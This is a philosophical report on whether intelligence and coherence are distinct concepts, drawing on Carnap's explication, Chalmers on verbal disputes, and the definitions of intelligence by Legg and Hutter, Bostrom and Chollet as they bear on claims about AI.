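# Intelligence and Coherence: Whether They Are Distinct Concepts, and How Definitions Affect Claims about AI

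## Words, concepts and definitions

People have long attributed intelligence and coherence to minds, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now attribute them to machines. Very roughly, intelligence concerns how well something solves problems or gets things done, and coherence concerns how well its beliefs, choices and actions fit together. Could a very intelligent machine have many conflicting aims, or is that a contradiction in terms?

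Some writers on AI hold that a system cannot become more intelligent without becoming more coherent. Others hold that the two can vary separately, and a few report measurements in which one rises while the other falls. This matters to the dispute over AI risk, because a machine that steadily pursues one bad aim poses a different danger from one whose actions work against each other. But two people who agree about how every machine behaves can still disagree on this question because they use the words differently. It therefore helps to know what sort of claim each writer is making, and philosophers have long used methods for working this out.

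### Words, concepts and properties

A word is part of a language. A property is a way that something can be, and many things can share it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties*, a stone and a guinea pig share the property of weighing one kilogram. A concept is a way of thinking about something, which a person can have or lack. *Properties concepts and empirical identity* uses heat to illustrate the difference between properties and concepts. Scientists found that heat and molecular kinetic energy (the energy of moving molecules) are the same property, but someone who knows no science can think about heat without having the concept of molecular kinetic energy.

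The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* (1999) surveys the long debate over whether properties exist independently of minds and language. This report does not depend on the outcome of that debate, but words, concepts and properties are studied in different ways. We learn about a word by studying the people who use it, and about a concept by reflecting on what a person must grasp to have it. To learn about a property, we usually have to examine the things that have it. The question "Are intelligence and coherence distinct?" could be about words, concepts or properties, and the answers may differ.

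### How two notions can be related

Two words are most closely related when they express the same concept. "Woodchuck" and "whistle-pig," for example, name the same animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) observes that somebody may still learn from a zoologist that all woodchucks are whistle-pigs. This is arguably a fact about a name. Few people would say that "intelligence" and "coherence" express the same concept in ordinary English.

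"Triangular" and "trilateral" are a more instructive pair. A triangular figure has three angles, a trilateral figure has three sides, and no figure could be one without being the other. The concepts still differ, since a person who is weak at geometry could believe that a shape has three angles without believing that it has three sides. Philosophers disagree about whether these are two properties or one. David Lewis, an American metaphysician, counted properties as the same whenever exactly the same possible things have them, so on his view there is only one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which two finer-grained concepts correspond to a single property. On either view, two different concepts can apply to exactly the same things in every possible case. So showing that the concept of intelligence differs from the concept of coherence does not show that anything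 could be intelligent and incoherent.

Investigation sometimes reveals an identity that reflection alone could not. People had the concept of water for thousands of years before chemists established that water is H2O, and they were not confused about the concept. According to a widely held view that goes back to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, the identity is nonetheless necessary, so a liquid with another composition would not be water even if it closely resembled water. If intelligence turned out to be a kind of coherence in this way, researchers would have to discover that through investigation, not from a dictionary definition.

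One concept may also contain another. The concept of murder contains the concept of killing, so anyone who understands the words knows, without investigating any crimes, that every murder is a killing, though not every killing is a murder. A murder in which nobody died is therefore a contradiction in terms. The claim that an incoherent superintelligence is also a contradiction in terms implies that the concept of superintelligence contains the concept of coherence in the same way.

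A correlation between two properties is much weaker than a conceptual link. Taller people tend to weigh more, but the idea of height doesn't involve weight, and some short people are heavy. Even a perfect correlation isn't a conceptual link. In a standard example from philosophy, all creatures with hearts have kidneys, and vice versa. A creature with a heart and no kidneys is still possible, and having a heart is a different property from having kidneys.

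### The test by cases

If one concept contains another, everything that falls under the first also falls under the second, so a single clear exception refutes a claim of containment. A killing in self-defence, for example, shows that "killing" does not contain "murder". Showing that neither of two concepts contains the other requires an example in each direction. For "red" and "round", a red brick and a green pea are enough. For intelligence and coherence, the test requires a clear example of something intelligent but not coherent, and another of something coherent but not intelligent.

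A counterexample need not be real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes definitions with no actual counterexamples from those with no possible ones. "The first President of the United States" picks out only George Washington, but someone else could have won the office. An imaginary case is therefore fair evidence against a claim of necessity, provided that the case is possible. However, a case that seems imaginable may not be possible. One can seem to imagine water that is not H2O, which shows that the concepts of water and H2O differ. If Kripke and Putnam are right, it does not show that such water could exist.

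The example must also be clear, which is the main difficulty. Somebody who thinks that intelligence requires coherence will say that a brilliant, self-defeating person is merely clever, or has great abilities but little intelligence. The example will persuade nobody unless both sides can judge who is intelligent without relying on their views about coherence. Hardly anyone is perfectly coherent or wholly incoherent, so the claim in dispute is often that whatever is more intelligent is more coherent. A counterexample to that claim needs a pair in which the more intelligent member is the less coherent one. Finding that a highly intelligent person is slightly inconsistent does not refute it.

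Nor does a failure to find exceptions prove that two concepts are the same. Triangles and trilaterals have none, and the concepts still differ.

Individual cases are almost no evidence against a correlation, because a correlation is a claim about a whole population. Taller people tend to weigh more, even though some short people are heavy. Only a count across a population could refute a correlation, and the result would hold only for that population. A person can therefore accept a convincing example of an incoherent genius and still expect most intelligent machines to be coherent, perhaps because whatever makes machines intelligent also tends to make them coherent. Similarly, a strong correlation among today's systems would not show that an exception is impossible.

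### What a definition is for

People who offer a definition may be doing several quite different things, and a counterexample has a different force against each.

Lexicographers report how speakers use a word, and so do philosophers who offer an account of what people mean by "know" or "free". A mismatch with established usage is an objection to such an account. A stipulation, by contrast, is a decision to use a word in a stated sense, whether or not anyone has used it that way before. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are then rational by definition, but the definition doesn't establish whether any exist or whether human beings are among them. Similarly, if a writer stipulates that "intelligent" means "effective and coherent", the sentence "intelligent machines are coherent" is true by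 definition. That gives no reason to expect coherence from a machine that other people call intelligent on other grounds.

Explication lies between reporting a term's existing meaning and stipulating a new one. It replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that suits some purpose. An explication has to respect the term's central uses but can depart from the others, so a counterexample counts for little unless it concerns a central use.

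To operationalise a concept is to choose a measurable quantity that stands for it in a study. *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings* (Swartz, 1997) lists operational definitions separately from stipulative and dictionary ones. A school that wants to know how well its pupils read, for example, might count the words each child reads aloud correctly in a minute. The count is useful and easy to repeat, but a child who pronounces every word correctly and understands nothing can also score highly. A critic who points to that child has found a limit of the measure but hasn't shown that the school miscounted. It would be an error, however, to report a finding about words per minute as a finding about how well pupils read.

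### Carnap on explication

Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher of science and logic, gave the standard account of explication in 1950. He called the old concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. Explication begins with an informal clarification of the explicandum, which separates its senses and collects examples and synonyms. Carnap thought this step necessary even though the explicandum is inexact. He also concluded that one explicatum can be better than another but none is the correct one, because the explicandum has no exact boundaries.

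Carnap judged explications by four criteria. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, works through Carnap's own example of replacing "warmer", understood as how things feel, with "temperature".

- Similarity: in most cases where people have used the old concept, they can use the new one. What feels warmer usually does have the higher temperature.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern the new concept. Thermometers supply them for temperature.
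- Fruitfulness: the new concept allows people to state many general laws or theorems. Temperature appears in the ideal gas law, which links it to pressure and volume.
- Simplicity: the rules for the concept, and the laws in which it appears, are simple. Carnap ranked this last. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains, one prefers the simplest of the candidates that already do well on the other three.

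These criteria can conflict. Astronomers accepted some loss of similarity in 2006, when the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is massive enough to be nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats this as a simple and largely unproblematic case, since the new concept kept most of the old usage and was much clearer. How much similarity to give up depends on the concept's purpose. Someone who wants a concept for scientific use will give up more than someone who wants to clarify the everyday idea.

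An explication can also split one concept into several. Carnap found that "probability" covered two concepts, which he called probability₁ and probability₂. Probability₁ is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. Probability₂ is the long-run relative frequency of an outcome, such as lung cancer among German men under thirty. Counting patients can settle a claim about that frequency. For Carnap, a claim about evidential support was a matter of logic, settled by working out what follows from the rules of a chosen formal language, and no count of patients could overturn it. Two statisticians who argued about "probability" in these different senses would talk past each other, and both could be right. "Intelligence" and "coherence" may well each cover more than one concept too, in which case the relation between them depends on which sense of each word is meant.

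### Strawson's objection

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this procedure cannot solve philosophical problems about ordinary concepts. To lay down rules for a scientific concept, he wrote, is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

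Pinder reconstructs the argument behind the joke with the example of a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to side with either of them, so apparently the plate is neither. If "warm" and "cold" are replaced with "high temperature" and "low temperature", the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer will show that at least one of them is wrong. But the replacement doesn't explain what was wrong with the original reasoning or why it was tempting. Strawson allowed that a replacement closer to the everyday concept might help somewhat. He thought the help would then come from explaining how the new concept resembles the old one and differs from it, and that anyone who could explain this would hardly need the new concept.

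Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but too crude for some. Nobody objects, he argued, when a bacteriologist instead slices specimens with a microtome, a precision cutting instrument. The comparison fails for a reason that Patrick Maher, a later defender of explication, pointed out. The bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's philosopher has a question about the everyday concept.

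Maher's own reply is better. One can keep both concepts, prove something about the exact one, and then ask whether the result also holds for the vague one. Trying this often reveals that the original question was ambiguous. If the two concepts have agreed in other cases, that is some reason to expect them to agree here. One can also try to translate the proof back into everyday terms and see whether it still looks sound. Pinder accepts that this makes explication relevant to questions about the old concept, but notes that it works only while the old concept stays in use, so it does not defend replacing that concept outright. Belleri, in *'You're changing the subject'*, finds that defenders of such projects rely on a loose notion of what a subject is, and that their critics can always answer with a strict one.

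An exact definition of intelligence or coherence is harmless, and often very helpful, for predicting how a certain sort of machine will behave. But anyone who claims to have shown that intelligence *as people ordinarily understand it* requires coherence must take the further step that Maher describes.

### Verbal disputes and how to detect them

A verbal dispute is a disagreement that exists only because the parties use a word differently. The best-known example comes from the American philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk always stays between them. The question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on what "going round" means, and that once the meanings are distinguished, there is nothing left to dispute.

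Distinguishing senses is harder when nobody can define the word, so the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, proposes a procedure that does not start from definitions. It has these steps:

1. Bar the disputed word, together with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary about which the parties still disagree, and whose settlement would at least partly settle the original question.
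3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If the new sentence also looks suspicious, they can repeat the procedure on it.
4. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was probably verbal all along.

When the argument is about what something *is*, Chalmers adds the "subscript gambit". He gives each party's account its own label, X₁ and X₂, and asks whether the parties disagree about anything concerning X₁ or X₂.

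In the squirrel case, the two parties stop using "go round" and use two new terms instead. "Circles₁" means passing from the north of the animal to its east, south, west and then north again. "Circles₂" means passing from the front of the animal to its right, back, left and then front again. Both parties agree that the man circles₁ the squirrel but does not circle₂ it, since the squirrel faces him throughout. They also agree about the tree and about every movement of the man and the squirrel. The dispute was therefore verbal, because no disagreement remains once "go round" is removed.

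Other disputes remain even when people stop using the disputed term. Two people may disagree about whether free will is possible if earlier causes fix every event. Once they stop saying "free will", they may find that they still disagree about whether anyone in such a world deserves blame. This disagreement is substantive, and clearer than the original one. Many disputes are partly verbal and partly substantive. Agreement can also be verbal. Two people may both accept that "intelligence requires coherence" but mean different things by it.

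To apply the method to machines, suppose one person says that a highly intelligent machine must have consistent aims, and another denies it. Let "intelligent₁" mean reliably successful at reaching its goals over long periods, and let "intelligent₂" mean able to solve hard problems in many fields when someone poses them. If the first person makes the claim only about intelligence₁, the second denies it only about intelligence₂, and each accepts what the other says, then their dispute is only about the word. They may still disagree about whether engineers who build a machine that is intelligent₂ will also have built one that is intelligent₁, which is a question about machines that evidence can help answer.

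A word can also change sense within one person's argument, which is called equivocation. A simple example is: a feather is light, nothing light is dark, therefore no feather is dark. The equivocation is harder to notice in this argument: successful pursuit of goals takes consistent aims; intelligence is successful pursuit of goals; the newest AI model gets the highest marks in difficult examinations, so it is the most intelligent; therefore it must have the most consistent aims. The first half of the argument concerns intelligence₁, but the examination marks are evidence of intelligence₂. The conclusion needs a further premise connecting the two, which may be true but has to be argued for.

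Chalmers grants that verbal disputes can matter a great deal, such as those over what counts as "murder" in a court or as "torture" in politics. The dispute over how to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities at about the human level or above, may well be another such case. But Chalmers denies that settling how a word is used tells anyone more about the thing itself.

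The philosophers Jonathan Schaffer and Timothy Williamson challenged Chalmers on this point. They argued that even if the parties agree on everything about X₁ and X₂, there may still be a fact about which one really is X, just as it is a fact that water is H2O, and that this fact is worth knowing. Chalmers replies that once the other facts are settled, the remaining question affects nothing important except how people use a word.

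Chalmers names a limit that is harder to get around, which is that a language may lack other words for stating a disagreement. If two people disagree about whether an act is morally right, and the method bars "right", "ought" and every other moral term, they may be unable to state their disagreement even though it was never about words. He thinks the same holds for "conscious", and he calls disputes of this sort bedrock disputes. Failing to restate such a dispute without the barred terms does not show that it was verbal, so one has to decide that on other grounds. Chalmers expects bedrock terms to be rare, and "intelligent" does not look like one of them, at least where the argument is about what a machine can do and how steadily it does it, since there are plenty of other words for both.

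## What "intelligence" has been taken to mean

Whether intelligence includes coherence depends on the definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and computer scientists. Some include a form of coherence. For the engineer James Albus, intelligent action achieves subgoals that support a system's "ultimate goal", so a machine with no ultimate goal could not be intelligent. The psychologist Joseph Peterson defined intelligence as a mechanism that gives many stimuli "a somewhat unified effect in behavior". Other definitions do not include coherence, such as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems", which a machine could have even if its aims were incoherent.

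### The general factor in test scores

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised a test of thirty short tasks, such as naming parts of the body and counting coins. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that the results predicted children's performance at school well. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test also tend to do well on the others. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few quantities that underlie many correlated scores, yields one quantity common to all the tests. Psychologists call it the general factor, or *g*. Arthur Jensen, one of its best-known defenders, identified intelligence with *g*.

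The general factor describes a pattern across many people, in which those who score higher on vocabulary also tend to score higher on shape puzzles. This pattern does not show that one person's abilities support each other, let alone that the person's aims do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) expects that if people were tested on sprinting, marathon running, swimming and throwing basketballs, their results would likewise correlate and a physical general factor would emerge. An athlete could score high on that factor and still have conflicting plans, such as entering two races on the same afternoon.

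Test designers also try to keep some ingredients of an orderly life out of the score. The British psychologist Cyril Burt wanted to exclude the effects of a child's "zeal, interest, industry". The examiner chooses the questions, so the person taking the test need not choose a goal, and has to stick to the examiner's only until time runs out. Someone with a very high score may therefore abandon every project after a week. (The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued for a related reason that the tests miss much of what makes people rational.)

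Critics often object that the tests capture only part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that the scores are stable over time and predict academic performance. The tests therefore measure something important, even if it is not everything people mean by the word. The psychologist Edwin Boring's view that intelligence is whatever the tests measure is a weaker reply, because it is a stipulation and gives critics no reason to agree.

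The general factor is harder to defend as a definition of intelligence for machines. An IQ score compares a person with a human population, and some of the test's tasks, such as remembering digits, are trivial for a computer. A deeper problem is that high scores are evidence of general ability in people because of how people achieve them, and a machine may achieve them differently. Nobody is born knowing chess, for example, so a person who plays it well must have learned it. Chollet argues that the same ability to learn would serve that person in other fields, whereas a chess program may have no such ability.

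### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply to people, dogs, flies and robots. They distilled the definitions they had collected into one of their own, in which intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They count anything that observes and acts as an agent. Each time the agent chooses an action, its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how good the agent's situation is.

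In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

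Legg and Hutter then turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. How the agent works inside does not matter.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
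- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ over the whole future. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A simple environment has a short description.
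- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it, so simple environments count for more. The reason is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. With these weights, an agent that follows the principle does well on average.
- Σ (sigma) means that one adds up the weighted rewards from all the environments.
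- Υ (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very high reward in chess but little in other environments, so its universal intelligence is very low. A crude program that only records which actions have brought reward would score higher, because it could exploit simple patterns in almost every environment.

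A toy case shows how coherence affects the score. Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A steady agent earns 0.8 in each, so its score is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.70. A second agent has the same abilities but defeats its own plans in the two more complex environments. It earns only 0.4 in those, so its score is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.55. The table adds a gifted agent, which would earn 1.0 in every environment if it did not also defeat its own plans in the two more complex ones, and a dull agent, which never works against itself.

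| Agent | Reward at weight 1/2 | Reward at weight 1/4 | Reward at weight 1/8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Self-defeating | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Gifted but self-defeating | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Dull but steady | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

The first two agents differ in score only because one is less coherent. But the gifted agent scores higher than the steady one despite being less coherent, so on this definition the more intelligent of two agents need not be the more coherent.

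Incoherence lowers the score only where it reduces reward, and in some environments the reward is the same whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter also describe an environment that rewards the agent each time its action differs from the previous one. The best strategy there is to alternate between up and down forever, which an observer who didn't know the rewards might mistake for indecision.

The link is tighter at the top of the scale. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward, so it cannot lose expected reward by working against itself. But no computer could run AIXI, and an agent below the maximum can lose some reward by working against itself and still score very well.

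The reward also comes from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter chose this so that one agent could face many goals, much as a trainer can use treats to teach a dog many tricks. The score therefore does not depend on whether the agent has goals of its own. A machine that only counted grains of sand, whatever the reward, would have one fixed goal and a low score. A machine that did whatever its current environment rewarded could score high, even though an observer comparing its behaviour across environments would find no common goal.

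Legg and Hutter considered whether something could be intelligent without any objective. They answered that perhaps it could in an abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. They were less sure where the reward belongs. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they conceded that the most accurate model would have a separate goal system, which would interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly. They could not let the agent control its own rewards, because a perfect agent would give itself the maximum. For convenience, they made the goal system part of the environment.

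Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the definition takes the agent, its environment and its goals as given. In their view, general intelligence begins earlier, in "the formation or identification of the problems to be solved". They propose using the word for the process of self-organisation that brings agents and their goals into existence. The objection is fair where coherence is concerned, because an agent's goals may become consistent, or fail to, during that process. However, Weinbaum and Veitas admit that nobody can ever speak clearly about this concept, so it would be very hard to measure. They offer it as a complement to the usual definition, which they accept for a narrower kind of intelligence.

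Other critics say that the definition covers too much. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. If such a table covered enough situations, it would have a high universal intelligence, but many people would deny that it was intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they care only about how well an agent works, not how it gets its results.

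Another objection is that nobody can calculate the score, since no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a practical test. The best definition of a random sequence can't be computed either, so statisticians check sequences for particular regularities instead. This is a good defence of the formula as an ideal, but it means that any claim about the universal intelligence of a real machine is an estimate from a sample of environments, and the choice of sample may greatly affect the result.

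### Capability and competence

In the toy case, the steady agent and the self-defeating agent can do the same things. The self-defeating agent would also earn 0.8 everywhere if it used its abilities fully. A system's capability is what it can do when it applies its abilities fully to a task. Its competence is how well it actually achieves things, after any losses from using those abilities poorly. Both agents have a capability of 0.70, but incoherence lowers the self-defeating agent's competence by 0.15, to 0.55.

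If intelligence is capability, the two agents are equally intelligent and differ only in coherence. If intelligence is competence, the steady agent is more intelligent because it is more coherent. Two people could agree about every number in the table and still disagree about whether the agents are equally intelligent, which makes this a verbal dispute in Chalmers's sense.

A definition of intelligence by results ties it more closely to coherence than a definition by ability does, because wasted effort reduces results. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by results, and so does the psychologist Robert Sternberg, for whom "successful intelligence" is skill in achieving whatever one wants in life. A definition by ability, such as Minsky's, does not take waste into account. But even a definition by results does not make coherence necessary, since greater ability can outweigh greater waste, as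 it does for the gifted agent.

The choice of definition affects which hypotheses are easy to state. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently and sabotage themselves more. If intelligence means capability, researchers can test this directly by observation. If it means competence, self-sabotage lowers an agent's intelligence by definition, so the hypothesis can be true only where ability grows faster than the losses from self-sabotage.

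Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in taking the actions most likely to succeed, given what one knows, even if they turn out badly. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has worked this out and says yes, not knowing that the man will shoot whoever says yes to that note. A dim player who has noticed nothing may say no and live. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore uses *expected* reward across many environments, not the outcome on one occasion.

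The line between capability and competence is less clear for long tasks. Solving an equation in a minute doesn't take much steadiness of purpose, but writing a history of Rome does. Suppose a writer has the knowledge and the style but abandons every book after a chapter. One could say that the writer is able to write the history but uses that ability poorly, or that persistence is part of the ability. On the second view, even a definition of intelligence as ability would include some coherence once the tasks are long enough.

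### Skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has greatly influenced the debate about AI risk, defines intelligence by ability. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), he uses the word to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", where means-ends reasoning is working out how to achieve a given aim. He chose this narrow sense partly to separate intelligence from final goals, which he thinks can vary almost independently of it.

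This skill includes some coherence, because a good planner must be able to make the steps of a plan fit together. But the definition doesn't require the planner's ends to fit together. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. On Monday this man will gladly accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a mild headache on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about the agony as anyone would and would give a great deal to escape it.

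Bostrom says that Parfit's man could have impeccable instrumental rationality, and so great intelligence, but takes no position on whether the man is irrational. One might object that a person who predictably struggles to undo his own arrangements is poor at means-ends reasoning. Bostrom could answer that each choice is an excellent means to the ends the man has when he makes it. This answer is sound if one judges the man's reasoning choice by choice, but much weaker if one judges it over a lifetime. Parfit's man is therefore a case of intelligence without coherence only if one judges his reasoning choice by choice.

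Bostrom also allows, in a brief aside, that an agent could be superintelligent without having full instrumental rationality in every domain. He adds that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would need memory and would have to be integrated with the way the system makes decisions. Some intelligence may therefore be necessary for having a complicated set of aims, whether or not those aims are coherent.

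*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, objects that Bostrom does not keep to one sense of "intelligence" in his later book *Superintelligence*. It says the book also uses the word to mean the ability to perform nearly all human cognitive tasks, and to mean a single measurable quantity resembling IQ. The post accepts that an agent with planning skill alone might keep an absurd goal forever, but considers this much less likely if the agent could also ponder moral dilemmas and examine its own desires, as humans can.

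One commenter replied that a few underlying features may account for nearly all human reasoning ability, in which case the three senses would tend to go together in practice. Even if this conjecture is true, they would still be different concepts. The commenter also noted that people with a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy have had terrible aims. This is good evidence that reflection does not guarantee decent goals, but it does not show whether reflection makes a person's goals more consistent.

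### Efficiency in acquiring new skills

For Chollet, what a system can already do is not a measure of its intelligence. A programmer who writes out the answer to every question that a chatbot might receive has shown intelligence, but the chatbot has not. Developers can "buy" skill at almost any task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. For each task, the core of his formula is:

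skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Generalisation difficulty is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far a good solution must differ from one that was good enough in training. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet then weights each task by its value and averages over the tasks.

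Suppose two systems reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. If priors and experience total 0.2 for the first system and 0.4 for the second, the first scores 2 and the second scores 1. The first is twice as intelligent on this task because it needed half as much information to reach the same skill.

The full formula includes the probability that learning succeeds, so a system that reaches the required skill on only half of its attempts gets half the score. This penalizes failure rather than inconsistency. If two tasks are alike in difficulty and value, a system that always learns one and never learns the other gets the same average score as a system that learns each of them half the time, even though the first is entirely predictable and the second is erratic.

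The formula doesn't include coherence of aims either. Chollet assumes that the system tries to do well at each task, and he does not model why it should. He also assumes, for simplicity, that it starts each task with only its built-in knowledge, so nothing it does in one task can undo what it did in another. He notes that one could extend the framework to systems that keep learning throughout their lives.

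The look-up table would score high on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence because it performs well, but close to zero on Chollet's because someone put in all the answers beforehand. Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for every possible agent. He thinks intelligence can be measured only relative to a chosen range of tasks, and that for now the sensible choice is the range that matters to humans.

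Some people find Chollet's definition too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, expresses doubt that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that efficiency varies greatly between stages of learning, so it is an awkward substitute for the everyday concept. Chen also worries that researchers who adopted the definition might improve how AI systems learn but neglect what the systems can usefully do.

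Chollet's defence is that he never offered the "one true" definition. He wanted a concept that would guide research and, in Carnap's terms, gave up some similarity to the everyday concept for fruitfulness. This defence works for his purpose, but conclusions about everyday intelligence would still need Maher's further step.

### Prediction, and benefiting from it

Other definitions equate intelligence with the ability to predict. In one of Chen's examples, you expect a thirty-minute walk to school, notice after twenty minutes that you are only halfway, predict that you will be late, and start to run. Supporters of this view think the brain's main function is to make predictions and correct them. They add that many intelligence tests consist of predicting the next item in a sequence.

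Such a definition requires some coherence of belief. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 70 per cent chance of no rain must be wrong about at least one of them, so very accurate predictions cannot contradict each other very much. The definition does not require coherent aims or actions, because a perfect forecaster could want incompatible things or nothing at all.

Chen, who compares definitions by Carnap's criteria, raises two objections to this view. First, if two people both foresee rain but only one takes an umbrella, a definition based on prediction counts them as equally intelligent. Second, it counts a weather-forecasting system as intelligent, though most people would say it isn't. Chen therefore proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. The second part, which Chen calls "gainability",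 consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting situations would be. Under this definition, the person with the umbrella is more intelligent than the other, and the weather system isn't intelligent because it gains nothing from its forecasts.

This amendment moves the definition from capability towards competence, but people may disagree about what counts as a benefit. For example, whether an animal that licks its wound seems intelligent depends on whether the observer thinks licking heals wounds or infects them. Chen accepts this, on the ground that the ordinary concept of intelligence is partly subjective too. A more serious problem is that Chen also calls a subject highly intelligent if it has many ideas for action but predicts poorly, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires accurate prediction.

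Chen's definition also requires more coherence than Legg and Hutter's in one respect, because the agent itself assigns value to situations. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the reward comes from outside the agent, so there is always a fact about how well it has done, however confused it is. Under Chen's definition, an agent that valued solitude at three o'clock and company at four, and acted on each in turn, would have gained by one standard and lost by the other, and there might be no answer to whether it had benefited. An agent's values must therefore stay the same for at least as long as it takes to act on a prediction and benefit from the result.

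## What "coherence" has been taken to mean

People use "coherence" to mean several things besides steady values. The philosopher Neta observes in *Coherence* that, at its simplest, the word means sticking together. Beliefs, preferences, the parts of an engine, and a person's actions over thirty years can all stick together or fail to. Writers on AI use the same word for all of these. Some also use it for how consistently a model repeats its mistakes, or for how evenly a system's abilities are spread.

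Different uses of "coherence" cause misunderstandings. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) criticised a study suggesting that more capable AI models may be less coherent. One commenter found the study's premise ridiculous, since AI companies are competing to build agents that stay coherent for longer. Another thought that coherence, in one reasonable sense, does not typically rise with capability. Both may be right, because an agent can stay on one task all day even if its abilities fit together badly.

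### Consistency of belief

Beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together. Someone who believes that it is raining, that rain makes the streets wet and that the streets are dry has inconsistent beliefs. Degrees of confidence can conflict too, like those of the forecaster who gave both rain and no rain a 70 per cent chance. A forecaster who bets on those chances will consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so if the forecaster buys both, they spend $1.40 and get a dollar back whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

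Confidence can also be consistent at every moment and still change in an inconsistent way. In an example from Neta, you think a coin is fair, and you pay fifty cents for two bets. The first pays a dollar if the next two tosses both land heads, and the second pays fifty cents if the first toss lands tails. Each is worth 25 cents by your reckoning. The first toss lands heads, and for no good reason your confidence in a second head falls to 40 per cent. You will now accept forty cents in return for promising to pay a dollar if the second toss lands heads. If it does, you collect a dollar and hand it over, and if it doesn't, no more money changes hands. Either way you have paid fifty cents and received forty. If the first toss had landed tails, you would have broken even, so you could lose money but never make any. (Neta's own table shows a loss of sixty cents after two heads, but the bets as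 stated come to ten.)

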